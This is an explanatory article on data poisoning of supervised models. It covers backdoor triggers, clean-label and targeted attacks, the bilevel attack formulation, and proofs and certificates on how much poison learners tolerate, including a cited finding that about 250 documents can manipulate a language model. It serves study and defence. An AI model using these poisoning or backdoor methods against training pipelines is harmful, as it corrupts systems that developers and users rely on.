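# How Training Conditions Affect the Vulnerability of Supervised Models to Data Poisoning

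## Supervised learning, data poisoning and the conditions of training

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or relabelling training examples to alter how a machine-learning model behaves after training. An attacker may need only the ability to upload photographs to a public website, or to submit files to a service that later trains on them, and never needs access to the finished model. The harm depends partly on the poison and partly on the training conditions, meaning anything fixed before or during training that can change the poison's effect. These conditions include the source of the data, the number of clean examples, the choice of model, its starting weights and the training procedure.

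Supervised learning fits a model to examples that carry labels. For an image classifier, an example might be a photograph $x_i$ with the label $y_i$, "cat" or "dog". The model $f_\theta$ turns a photograph into a prediction using its weights $\theta$, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how far the prediction lies from the label. Training looks for the weights with the smallest average loss over all $n$ examples:

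$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

For neural networks, the training program searches for weights step by step. For each example in a batch, it uses the gradient to compute the direction of weight change that would lower that example's loss fastest. It then averages these directions and moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction. The formula does not depend on where an example came from. Every example contributes a term to the average, so anyone who supplies examples has some influence over the weights.

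A simple example shows how much one attacker can change a trained model. Suppose the model is a single number, and training minimizes the squared distance between that number and the labels. Training then returns the mean of the labels. If 99 honest people each supply the label 0 and one attacker supplies 100, the mean is 1. If the attacker supplies 10,000, it is 100. Adding more honest examples dilutes the attack, and capping the label values limits it.

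A classifier has that cap built in, since the attacker can only choose among the existing classes, but an attacker can still change its predictions for a small region of the data. Suppose a training set of 50,000 photographs contains ten near-identical copies of one picture, six labelled "cat" and four labelled "dog". Under the usual logarithmic loss, a flexible enough model does best by giving that picture a 60% probability of "cat", and the other 49,990 photographs hardly matter. An attacker who controls a tiny fraction of the dataset can therefore still supply most of the examples in the region they want to affect.

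### What attackers aim for

A threat model states what the attacker knows, can change and wants. The wants differ a good deal.

An availability attack lowers a model's overall accuracy. For example, an attacker might swap the labels on a third of the cat and dog photographs, causing the classifier to mislabel new pictures of both animals. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cautions that simple label-flipping may need a large percentage of poisoned examples to work. The earliest known poisonings were availability attacks, first against software that detects computer worms and then against spam filters.

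Targeted poisoning aims to change a model's output on one chosen input, which the attacker leaves unaltered. For example, an attacker who wants the model to classify one photograph of a dog as "cat" can add several near-copies of it, labelled "cat", to the training data. The model still classifies every other dog as a dog. Other attacks target a whole subpopulation, such as all photographs of one breed. Vassilev and colleagues report that these attacks need only a small number of poisoned examples, proportional to the size of the subpopulation.

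A backdoor is a learned response that appears only when an input contains the attacker's trigger. For example, an attacker might paste a small yellow square into the corner of some dog photographs and relabel them "cat". The trained model still recognises ordinary dogs, but it labels a dog with a yellow square as a cat. Vassilev and colleagues date the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues presented BadNets, which also used a small patch as a trigger. A trigger can also be a physical object, such as the sunglasses and earrings that Wenger and colleagues used to poison face recognition systems. Unlike the other attackers, a backdoor attacker has to tamper with the training data and then also put the trigger in the input they want the model to get wrong.

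All the examples so far involve dirty-label poison, in which the attacker has changed the labels. Clean-label poison carries correct labels, so a person checking the data would see a cat marked "cat" and find nothing wrong. This is often the more realistic case. For example, an attacker can submit a program file to a platform that collects malware, but antivirus tools will label it.

Each aim has a clean-label version, and each works a little differently:

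- For targeted poisoning, Shafahi and colleagues used feature collision. The attacker takes a correctly labelled cat photograph and changes its pixels slightly until the network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of the chosen dog. Training then pulls that region of the representation towards "cat", and the dog goes with it.
- For a backdoor, the attacker pastes the yellow square only onto cats. The square now predicts "cat", but so does the cat, and the model has less reason to rely on the square. Clean-label backdoors do typically need more poisoned examples, according to Vassilev and colleagues.
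- For an availability attack, the attacker can use delusive perturbations, small changes to the inputs of correctly labelled training examples that lower accuracy on clean data. If every cat carries a faint pattern of stripes and every dog a faint pattern of dots, the model can reach a low loss by detecting stripes and dots, and it then fails on clean photographs, which have neither.

### Why clean accuracy cannot reveal a backdoor

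Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Developers look at it first, and it is usually enough to reveal an availability attack. Vassilev and colleagues observe that these attacks cause a large drop in standard performance metrics, so routine monitoring tends to catch them, although late.

Test accuracy is nearly useless for detecting a backdoor. If a clean model and a backdoored one give identical answers on every image without the trigger, their test accuracies can differ by at most the share of test images that contain the trigger. If the attacker has picked a pattern that never occurs naturally, that share is zero and the two accuracies are equal, however large the test set. Targeted poisoning is almost as hard to detect this way, since one changed answer among 10,000 test images moves accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

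The attack success rate, the share of attacked test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted, would expose a backdoor, but computing it requires the trigger, which the defender does not have. The defender is unlikely to guess it, since even a five-by-five patch of black or white cells in one fixed position allows about 33.5 million patterns. Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues, instead uses optimisation to look for a pattern that reliably causes misclassification, though methods of this type generally assume a fixed trigger. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without further assumptions about the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

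### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The attacker moves first and the learner second, which gives poisoning a nested mathematical form. Write $C$ for the clean data, $P$ for the poison, $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of poisons the attacker is able to make, and $G$ for the attacker's gain. The attacker solves

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{A}} \; G\big(\theta^*(P)\big), \qquad \theta^*(P) \in \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|C|+|P|}\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, C \cup P} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big)$$

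The lower level, on the right, is ordinary supervised learning on the mixed data. At the upper level, the attacker chooses the poison that makes the resulting model as good as possible for the attacker. An attacker who alters existing examples instead of adding new ones replaces part of $C$ with $P$.

The kind of attack depends on $G$. For an availability attack, $G$ is the average loss on clean test inputs. For targeted poisoning, it is the negative of the loss on the one chosen photograph, measured against the label the attacker wants. For a backdoor, it is the same quantity averaged over photographs with the trigger, usually with the requirement that the loss on clean photographs stays low. The set $\mathcal{A}$ defines the limits on the attacker: how many examples, whether their labels may change, and how far each input may move (the perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$).

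Solving this exactly takes a lot of computation, because the attacker has to train a model on each candidate poison to find out how well it works. To improve a poison by small adjustments, the attacker would have to work out how changing one pixel would shift the weights at the end of training. Researchers have done this for simple models such as support vector machines and linear regression, though Vassilev and colleagues note that such attacks may need full knowledge of the model and its training data.

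Attackers use shortcuts to poison neural networks. Witches' Brew, an attack by Geiping and colleagues, first computes the gradient that would train the model to give the target photograph the wrong label. It then adjusts the poisoned images until their training gradients point in the same direction, so that training on them also pushes the model towards that wrong label. An attacker who cannot see the victim's model can craft the poisoned images on a substitute model, but they may not work on the victim's.

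The formula assumes that training finds the exact minimum. Real training runs a particular procedure from particular starting weights for a limited time, and two runs on identical data can end with different weights. The lower level would be more accurate if it defined $\theta^*$ as whatever the chosen procedure produces from $C \cup P$. The training conditions all belong to this lower level, and changing them can make the same poison stronger or weaker without any action by the attacker.

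### Two meanings of "adversarial training conditions"

The phrase "adversarial training conditions" can mean training on data that an adversary may have tampered with, as just described. It can also refer to adversarial training, an algorithm in which the trainer deliberately alters inputs, normally to make the model resist evasion attacks. In an evasion attack, someone changes an input after training so that the model misclassifies it. Here "adversarial training" always means the algorithm.

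Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method and Madry and colleagues developed it into its standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner step holds the weights fixed and looks for the change $\delta_i$, no larger than $\varepsilon$, that raises the loss on example $i$ the most. The usual search method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that increases the loss and shrinks the change back to the limit if it exceeds $\varepsilon$. The outer step then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered image, which keeps its original label. Both steps repeat, with new alterations computed for the updated weights. With ten search iterations, each weight update takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. The finished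 model is also usually less accurate on unaltered images.

Both formulas nest one optimisation inside another, but they differ in when the attacker acts. A poisoner fixes the data before training starts, while in adversarial training the trainer acts as the attacker, repeatedly, against the current weights. A trainer can also run adversarial training on poisoned data, and the inner step will then alter the poisoned images along with the clean ones.

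Whether adversarial training helps or hurts is the most disputed question in the field, and the dispute centers on the kind of pattern a model relies on. Robust features are predictive patterns that survive small changes to the input, while small changes destroy non-robust ones. The faint stripes on the cats are non-robust. If the inner step has a large enough budget to erase them or turn them into dots, the model can no longer lower its loss by detecting them and has to use something else, such as the shape of the animal. A bright yellow square may survive any change within a small budget, so a model trained to prefer robust features could come to rely on it more. In theory, then, there is reason to expect adversarial training to weaken some poisons and strengthen others.

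### Poisoning beside evasion and privacy attacks

NIST's taxonomy shows how these attacks relate to one another. The latest final version is the March 2025 edition, AI 100-2e2025. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November, open for comment until 18 December. The draft focuses on agentic systems, which take actions as well as make predictions.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on predictive models by the attacker's goal, the stage at which the attack occurs, and what the attacker controls and knows. Poisoning occurs during training. It violates availability when it degrades the model generally and integrity when it produces specific wrong answers, so targeted poisoning and backdoors are grouped with evasion. Privacy attacks extract information from a trained model. In membership inference, for instance, the attacker works out whether a person's record was in the training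 data, and in model extraction, the attacker uses the model's answers to build a copy. Vassilev and colleagues also distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the weights directly.

Poisoning a model during training can help a different adversary attack it later, so separating attacks by stage can mislead. In *SoK*, a survey of colluding adversaries, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) collected 28 papers on attacks during training that influence later attacks. They found evidence that poisoning can aid evasion, data reconstruction and several kinds of inference about the training data.

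Their explanation is based on memorisation. Poisoned examples tend to be unusual, and models memorise unusual examples more than common ones. An attacker can design the poison to widen the gap between the model's behaviour on its training records and on records outside the training set. In a common form of membership inference, the attacker guesses that a record was in the training set if the model's loss on it falls below some threshold, and a wider gap makes these guesses more accurate.

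Model extraction was the exception, and Duddu and colleagues tested it themselves. They used a white five-by-five patch to plant a backdoor in classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small colour images, then trained copies on the classifiers' outputs. With 25,000 queries, a copy of the clean CIFAR-10 classifier reached 85.9% accuracy, while copies of poisoned ones reached 75.7% to 78.9%.

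This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the accuracy of the poisoned originals had also dropped, from 87.4% to between 74.7% and 78.2%, so the copies were about as good as the models they copied. Agreement between copy and original also fell, from 89.6% to between 82% and 84%, which is better evidence that extraction became harder. The drop in the originals also shows that an aggressive backdoor can lower clean accuracy, although normal accuracy does not rule out a backdoor. Duddu and colleagues present their whole scheme as a heuristic based on correlations and do not claim to have found causes.

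### What the trainer can vary

Duddu and colleagues left the size of the training set and the capacity of the model out of their scheme, on the grounds that an attacker could not meaningfully manipulate such things without detection. The trainer, however, sets them as a matter of course. Researchers on poisoning have looked mainly at these conditions:

- The source of the data, which determines who can add or change examples and whether anyone checks them.
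- The amount of clean data. More of it lowers the poisoning rate, the poisoned share of the training set, but leaves the absolute number of poisoned examples where it was. The distinction matters because the number may count for more than the share: Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, cite a finding that roughly 250 documents suffice to manipulate a language model regardless of its size or the size of its dataset.
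- The model and its size. A flexible model can give a small region of inputs its own answer, as with the ten copies of one photograph. A rigid one has to compromise with the rest of the data.
- The starting weights. Many developers take a model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it on their own data, and some backdoors survive fine-tuning of the last few layers.
- The training procedure. One example is DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence by clipping its gradient and adding noise. It comes from research on privacy, where the aim is that no single record should change the model much, and a poisoned example is also a record. The price is often lower accuracy.
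- Adversarial training, including the size of its budget $\varepsilon$ and the sort of change it guards against.

Training conditions are hard to vary one at a time. An experimenter who doubles the clean data can keep the number of poisoned examples fixed, which cuts the poisoning rate by nearly half, or double that number to keep the rate fixed. Both choices are defensible, but they can give opposite answers about whether more data makes a model safer.

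## Proofs about how much poisoned data a learner can bear

Whether more clean data make a model safer depends on how fast the attacker's contribution grows. Proofs can answer this for particular cases because they fix that growth in advance. Some cover every learner, meaning every procedure that turns data into a model, however much computing power it uses. Others concern the best possible learner, which may be impractical to run. Many recent proofs analyse a single procedure on data assumed to have a particular form.

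### A limit on the poisoned share

The oldest limit belongs to a setting that theorists call malicious noise. Each time the learner draws an example, it receives a genuine one with probability $1-\eta$ and one of the attacker's choosing with probability $\eta$. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the data distribution and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ once $\eta$ reaches $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. (Here $\varepsilon$ is an error rate, not a perturbation budget.)

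A simplified version of the argument needs only two candidate rules. Suppose they agree everywhere except on one input, which makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean data. One rule labels it "cat" and the other "dog". The attacker spends every poisoned example on that input and always gives it the false label. True labels for the input then arrive at a rate of $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$ and false ones at a rate of $\eta$. The two rates are equal when

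$$(1-\eta)\,\varepsilon = \eta, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

At that point half the labels for the input are "cat" and half are "dog", whichever rule is true. The two situations produce identical data, so a learner can't tell them apart, however much data or computation it has. A learner that outputs a fixed rule has to pick one label, and if it picks the wrong one, it errs on the whole share $\varepsilon$. An attacker with a larger $\eta$ can produce the same data by leaving some of the examples it controls uncorrupted.

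For an error of 5%, the limit is $0.05/1.05$, or about 4.8%. At that limit, the attacker supplies about 476 of 10,000 training examples. The other 9,524 are genuine, and 5% of them, again about 476, concern the disputed input.

Kearns and Li's own proof differs slightly, with four inputs and separate sources of positive and negative examples, but it uses the same balancing. It applies to almost any set of candidate rules. More data cannot raise the limit, and the number of examples a learner needs grows rapidly as the malicious rate approaches it. In *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (1999) showed that when the malicious rate is below the limit by $\Delta$, a learner needs on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2 + d/\Delta$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, so halving $\Delta$ quadruples the first term. Here $d$ is the VC dimension,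 the largest number of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible combination.

The limit covers every learner that outputs a fixed rule, but a learner may instead output a rule that flips coins. On the disputed input, a coin flip is wrong half the time under either hypothesis, so the error there is $\varepsilon/2$ instead of a possible $\varepsilon$. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, constructed a learner that achieves this reduction in general. Its error approaches $\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, half the best guarantee for fixed rules and the lowest any learner can reach. With 4.8% of the data poisoned, the error guarantee falls from 5% to 2.5%. Blanc also showed that a fixed rule can do about as well if no single input is common in the data.

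Attackers can do more damage if they see the clean sample before choosing which examples to overwrite. Against such an attacker, the best guarantee is $2\eta$ for fixed rules and $\frac{3}{2}\eta$ for randomized ones. It falls to $\eta$ if the learner also knows the distribution of clean inputs or has a large enough sample of trustworthy unlabelled inputs. With 4% of the data corrupted, the three guarantees are 8%, 6% and 4%. A trainer who cannot vouch for the labelled data can therefore get a better guarantee by using a clean unlabelled set, although Blanc's procedure for doing so may take an impractical amount of computation.

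These numbers are low because the errors are malicious. Kearns and Li note that if labels are wrong at random, learners for some classes of rules can tolerate error rates close to 50%. The limit also depends on which examples the learner sees. For rules that require several conditions all to hold, such as "has fur and has whiskers", a learner that sees only positive examples can tolerate an error rate of less than $\varepsilon/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of possible conditions. With 21 possible conditions and a target error of 5%, that limit is 0.25%, about a nineteenth of the general limit.

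### Attacks on one chosen input

Malicious-noise theory is about average error, so it suits availability attacks. A targeted attacker knows which input will be tested before choosing the poison, and can aim all of it at that input. The natural measure for targeted attacks is the share of test inputs that the attacker could get misclassified, choosing new poison for each one.

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, studied how this share depends on how fast the attacker's budget grows. Assuming that some available rule classifies the clean data perfectly, they showed that every class of rules learnable from clean data stays learnable under attack if the budget grows more slowly than the sample.

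Their simplest learner shows why. Suppose the attacker has changed $b$ of $m$ examples. The learner draws about $\sqrt{m/b}$ examples at random and trains only on those. The chance that the draw includes any poison is at most $\sqrt{b/m}$. With a million examples and 1,000 poisons, the learner trains on about 32 examples, and the chance of contamination is about 3%. With 100 million examples and 10,000 poisons, it trains on 100, and the chance is 1%. As $m/b$ grows, the sample gets larger and contamination becomes less likely, so the error can fall towards zero. Discarding nearly all the data is impractical, but it proves that a good learner exists. This learner fails against an attacker who can predict the random draw, so for that case Gao and colleagues combined many models by vote.

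The answer changes when the attacker can poison a fixed proportion of the sample. The counterexample places the inputs on two parallel circles, one above the other, with "cat" on the upper circle and "dog" on the lower. A horizontal plane between the circles separates the classes. The attacker flips the labels on a short arc around the target on the upper circle and on the diametrically opposite arc of the lower one. A tilted plane then fits the altered labels perfectly.

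The poisoned data therefore look exactly like honest data from a different true rule. Any learner precise enough to learn the tilted plane from honest data will also learn it from the poisoned data and misclassify the target. The arcs can be as short as the attacker likes, so poisoning any fixed share of the data is enough, even 0.1%, once the sample is large enough. Each attack causes errors only on a short arc and barely affects ordinary test accuracy, but the attacker can target nearly any input this way, so the targeted error approaches 100%.

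The theorem covers only learners whose error on clean data can become small compared with the attacker's share, so it does not rule out defending against targeted poisoning at a constant rate. A learner that tolerates more error can ignore features of the data that short. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that the best achievable error is of order $d\eta$, again assuming that some rule is perfect on clean data. This is consistent with the two circles only if their learner's error does not approach zero when nobody attacks. A targeted attacker exploits precision on small regions. In experiments, Gao and colleagues also found that more accurate methods, such as convolutional networks, could be more vulnerable.

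The factor $d$ arises because the attacker knows which input will be tested. Suppose 20 rare inputs each make up 0.1% of the data, and the available rules allow any combination of labels on them. An attacker who can corrupt 0.1% of the data can overwrite roughly all the examples of whichever rare input is about to be tested, so the learner has to guess its label. The 20 inputs together make up 2% of tests, so guessing adds about 1 percentage point to the error rate. An attacker who did not know the target could erase only one of the inputs, which would add about 0.05 percentage points.

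These results assume that clean data contain no noise. If even the best available rule makes some errors, poisoning does more harm, especially to learners that don't use randomness. Suppose a single input is observed 10,000 times, and its label each time is a nearly fair coin toss. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, and almost always within 200. If the learner predicts the majority label, an attacker who knows the test label and can change 200 tosses can almost always make the opposite label the majority. This raises the error from about 50%, the best possible, to nearly 100%.

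Hanneke and colleagues proved that an attacker can force any deterministic learner to at least twice the error of the best rule. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) describe the same result as forcing the error close to 1. The two descriptions agree if the best rule's error is close to one half, as with the coin.

A randomised learner can avoid the cliff by letting its probability of predicting "heads" rise gradually with the count, so that a small change in the data makes a small change in the prediction. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the lowest achievable excess error, meaning error beyond that of the best rule, is of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$, up to logarithmic factors. If $d\eta$ is 1%, the error is of order 1% without noise, and the excess error is of order 10% with noise. Their learner picks a rule at random, and a rule's probability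 of being picked falls exponentially as its training error grows. This method is standard in differential privacy, the research area that produced DP-SGD.

More data will not remove this excess error if the attacker still controls the same share of it. Chornomaz and colleagues showed that for every learner, there is one fixed data distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of this order at infinitely many sample sizes. Cleaner labels help because they bring the problem closer to the noise-free case.

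### Certificates from partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a training procedure that, unlike the limits described so far, gives a guarantee about a particular prediction by a particular model. The trainer divides the training set into disjoint groups, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A fixed function of an example's content can determine its group, so an attacker who adds one example cannot change the other examples' groups.

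Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph, 35 for "dog" and 15 for "cat". Each inserted example reaches only one group, and so affects only one model. At worst, it changes one "dog" vote to "cat", making the count 34 to 16. After nine such changes, "dog" still wins 26 to 24, but a tenth could produce a tie. The prediction is therefore certain to withstand nine insertions, however the attacker designs them.

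The same argument covers deletions. Altering an example is equivalent to deleting it and inserting a new version, which may affect two models if the new version is assigned to a different group. A guarantee against nine insertions or deletions therefore covers only four alterations.

The trainer does not need to start from clean data. If the set that produced the 35 to 15 vote already contained nine or fewer inserted poisons, removing them could not have changed the verdict. The guarantee is only that the verdict is stable, and the models that agree on "dog" may all be wrong. Each certificate also covers only one photograph, and the vote on the next may be as close as 26 to 24.

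Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against more than 500 insertions. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, they certified at least half against nine. MNIST has 60,000 training images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000, so the insertions amount to about 0.8% and 0.02% of the training data. Models can learn digits from few examples, so the trainer can divide the data among many models and still get a decisive vote. Each model needs more examples to learn to classify colour photographs, and dividing CIFAR-10 among 50 models leaves only 1,000 for each.

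Semi-supervised learning relaxes this constraint if the attacker can change only labels. In a second version of the procedure, every model trains on all the images but uses only the labels from its own group.

### The lethal dose conjecture

If a learner needs $n$ clean examples to predict accurately, the partition scheme can train about $N/n$ accurate models on separate parts of a training set of $N$ examples. An attacker has to corrupt about half of these models to change a unanimous vote, so the scheme tolerates on the order of $N/n$ poisoned examples. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjectured that no method can improve on this order.

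The conjecture predicts different effects on the number and the rate of poisons a learner can tolerate. Suppose a task needs 500 clean examples. With 50,000 training examples, the tolerable number of poisons is on the order of 100. Doubling the data to 100,000 raises that number to about 200, but the tolerable rate stays at 0.2%. More clean data therefore help against an attacker who can supply only a fixed number of examples, but not against one whose contributions grow with the dataset. If the learner needed only 250 clean examples, both the tolerable number and the tolerable rate would double. On this view, data efficiency is itself a training condition that affects vulnerability, and possibly a more useful one than dataset size.

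The conjecture is about the best attainable robustness, so ordinary training may tolerate far fewer poisons. The conjecture could still hold if roughly 250 documents suffice to manipulate a language model regardless of dataset size, but the usual way of training such models would then be much less robust than the best attainable.

### How the shape of the data matters

In worst-case proofs, the attacker or the theorist can choose the most vulnerable data distribution, but real data may be less vulnerable. Suya and colleagues studied this possibility in 2023 in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* A linear learner separates the classes with a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions. A small calculation shows how much such a learner's robustness to poisoning can depend on the distribution.

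In a simple example, two equally common classes lie on a number line, with "dog" centred at −1 and "cat" at +1. The learner puts its boundary halfway between the averages of the two classes. For every 100 clean examples, an attacker adds five labelled "cat" at −8. The "cat" average falls from 1 to about 0.18, and the boundary moves from 0 to about −0.41. If each class follows a bell curve with standard deviation 0.2, the error on clean data stays below 0.1%, because hardly any dogs lie beyond the new boundary. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the error rises from 2.3% to about 6%.

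The damage also depends on the range of values the attacker may use. If the attacker may place the five examples at −20, the boundary moves nearly to the centre of the dog class, and the error is about 20% even for the narrow classes. A trainer who rejects implausible inputs shrinks this range.

The calculation describes one procedure under an availability attack. For targeted attacks, Gupta, Prabhu S and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, defined a measure of a dataset's robustness that does not depend on how the victim trains. It is the smallest number of training labels an attacker must flip for some linear classifier to fit all the resulting labels and give the target the attacker's chosen label. They proved that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient exact method that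 works for all datasets.

They therefore computed bounds. For an upper bound, their program adds more copies of the target than there are training examples, all with the attacker's label, trains a linear classifier, and counts the original examples it misclassifies. Flipping the labels of those examples would make the classifier fit the data perfectly. For a lower bound, the program splits the data into small parts, solves the problem exactly for each part, and adds the results.

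Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% of the training labels, for telling handwritten 0s from 4s, to about 31%, for predicting loan defaults. In one case, flipping two labels was enough to make the model classify a 0 as a 4. The lower bounds were much weaker. On the digits, the average upper bound was about 11 labels and the average lower bound was 0.03, so the true average could be almost anywhere between the two.

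High and low values of this measure can both mislead. The definition requires one linear classifier to fit every label after the flips, so a dataset that no linear classifier separates well gets a high value even if it is easy to poison. A low value means that a suitable classifier exists after few flips, but the victim's training may not find it. When Gupta and colleagues retrained on the poisoned digits, the target received the attacker's label only 17% of the time. On several text datasets, where they flipped far more labels, the figure was 97% or higher. The measure therefore describes what is possible across the whole class of linear classifiers, not what will happen to every learner or under a particular training procedure.

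### Theories of particular training procedures

Three theories from 2026 provide formulas, but each applies only to one family of procedures under assumptions about the data and the poison. None of them sets a limit on what a different learner could achieve.

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied kernel ridge regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs and penalises complicated solutions. It serves as a mathematical model of very wide neural networks. The attacker adds $m$ nearly identical mislabelled examples, and the theory assumes that these dominate the prediction near the triggered input. With a common measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical inputs, the poison shifts the prediction on the triggered input by

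$$\Delta f \;=\; s\,y\,\frac{m}{n\lambda + m},$$

where $s$ is the similarity between that input and the poisons, $y$ is the false label written as a number, $n$ is the size of the training set and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

Whether the number or the share of poisons matters depends on how the trainer sets the penalty $\lambda$, at least in this model. With 50,000 examples and $\lambda = 0.001$, the product $n\lambda$ is 50. Five poisons then produce 9% of the maximum shift, 50 produce half of it, and 500 produce 91%. If the trainer doubles the data and leaves $\lambda$ alone, the attacker needs twice as many poisons for the same effect. If the trainer also halves $\lambda$, as one might with more data, the attacker needs only the original number, so the extra data gives no protection.

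Granziol's trade-off arises from an additional penalty on how sharply the loss changes when the input changes, an approach closely related to adversarial training. The penalty weakens the influence of tightly clustered poisons, but it also strictly lowers a standard measure of the model's capacity to fit its training data and strictly raises the training error. Granziol calls this trade-off "unavoidable", but the proof covers only this defence within kernel ridge regression, and a worse fit to the training data need not mean worse predictions on new data. In Granziol's experiments with deep networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, however, stronger penalties always lowered test accuracy.

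The strength of the trigger is up to the attacker, and one might expect more to be better. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, proved otherwise for regularised generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. Their data form two bell-shaped clouds in many dimensions, one for each class. The attacker takes some examples from one class, adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ in a fixed direction and changes their labels. The trigger used after training has its own fixed strength, as a sticker on a road sign might. Under squared loss, the weight that the model learns to give the trigger direction is approximately

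$$h(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2},$$

with positive constants $A$, $B$ and $C$ that depend on the data, the poisoning rate and the regularisation. This rises to a peak at $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls towards zero.

A very weak trigger gives the model little to learn from. A very strong one makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that a small weight is enough, so the model responds only weakly to the ordinary trigger at test time. For example, if $A$ and $B$ are 1 and $C$ is 0.25, the weight is 0.8 at strength 1, peaks at 1 at strength 2, and drops to about 0.47 at strength 8. Accuracy on clean data keeps rising with $\alpha$ because easy poisons interfere less with the rest of the task. The formula for the peak also implies that an attacker with fewer poisons should make each trigger stronger. Cutting a small poisoning rate to a quarter of its value roughly doubles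 the best strength.

The theory assumes that the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples, and that the trigger direction is nearly unrelated to the difference between the classes. The second assumption is reasonable for a small patch in a corner. Flynn and colleagues saw the same peak in a neural network, ResNet-18, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned. The peak is of little help to a defender, because an attacker who can experiment will find it. According to the theory, the most damaging trigger direction under squared loss is the one in which clean data vary least.

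In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how quickly performance on clean data worsens as the poisoning rate $\eta$ rises, rather than attack success. When they trained language models on partly corrupted text, the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, followed a power law $C\eta^a$ with a non-integer exponent $a$.

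Standard smooth models cannot produce such an exponent. If the loss varies smoothly with the poisoning rate and clean training has reached a true minimum, the learned weights move in proportion to $\eta$. Error near a minimum grows with the square of the distance from it, so the damage is normally proportional to $\eta^2$. Halder and colleagues got the non-smooth behavior they needed from heavy-tailed data, where rare extreme examples carry much of the signal. Their learner is ridge regression that clips extreme values. A higher clipping threshold preserves more of the genuine signal but gives poisons more influence, and the best threshold depends on the poisoning rate.

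With the best threshold, the exponent depends on the amount of data relative to the number of dimensions. The parameter $q$ describes the tail of the data and is smaller for heavier tails. If the ratio of dimensions to examples stays fixed as the poisoning rate $\eta$ falls, the damage scales as $\eta^{q/(q+2)}$. If data are effectively unlimited, it scales as $\eta^{2-2/q}$. For $q = 4$, the exponents are 2/3 and 3/2, so removing nine tenths of the poison reduces the damage by a factor of about 4.6 in the first case and about 32 in the second. A smooth model would predict a factor of 100. According to this theory, cleaning a dataset reduces the damage much more when there are many examples per dimension.

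These exponents are exact for clipped regression with shifted labels, and simulations match them. Halder and colleagues present the link to language models as a modelling hypothesis. They propose that stopping training after a finite time acts like clipping, and they assume that the inverse of the loss's curvature has a heavy-tailed distribution, so that directions in which the loss is nearly flat are fairly common. They have some numerical evidence for the heavy tail.

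## Proofs about adversarial training on poisoned data

Adversarial training needs separate proofs because the trainer alters the poisoned examples again before learning from them. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) proves the main result in favour of adversarial training against delusive perturbations, which leave every label correct.

### An upper bound on clean loss

Suppose the attacker replaces each clean input $x_i$ with $x_i + p_i$, where $\|p_i\| \le \varepsilon$. Then for any model $f$,

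$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x_i + p_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The left side is the loss on the clean data, which the trainer never sees, and the right side is the loss that adversarial training minimises on the poisoned data. By lowering the right side, the trainer lowers an upper bound on the clean-data loss.

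The proof relies on the inner search covering every change $\delta_i$ up to size $\varepsilon$, including $-p_i$, which undoes the poison. The ball searched around each poisoned input therefore contains the clean input, so the largest loss in the ball is at least the loss at the clean input. For example, if the attacker brightens a pixel from 0.50 to 0.53 and the budget is 0.03, the trainer searches from 0.50 to 0.56, which includes the original value.

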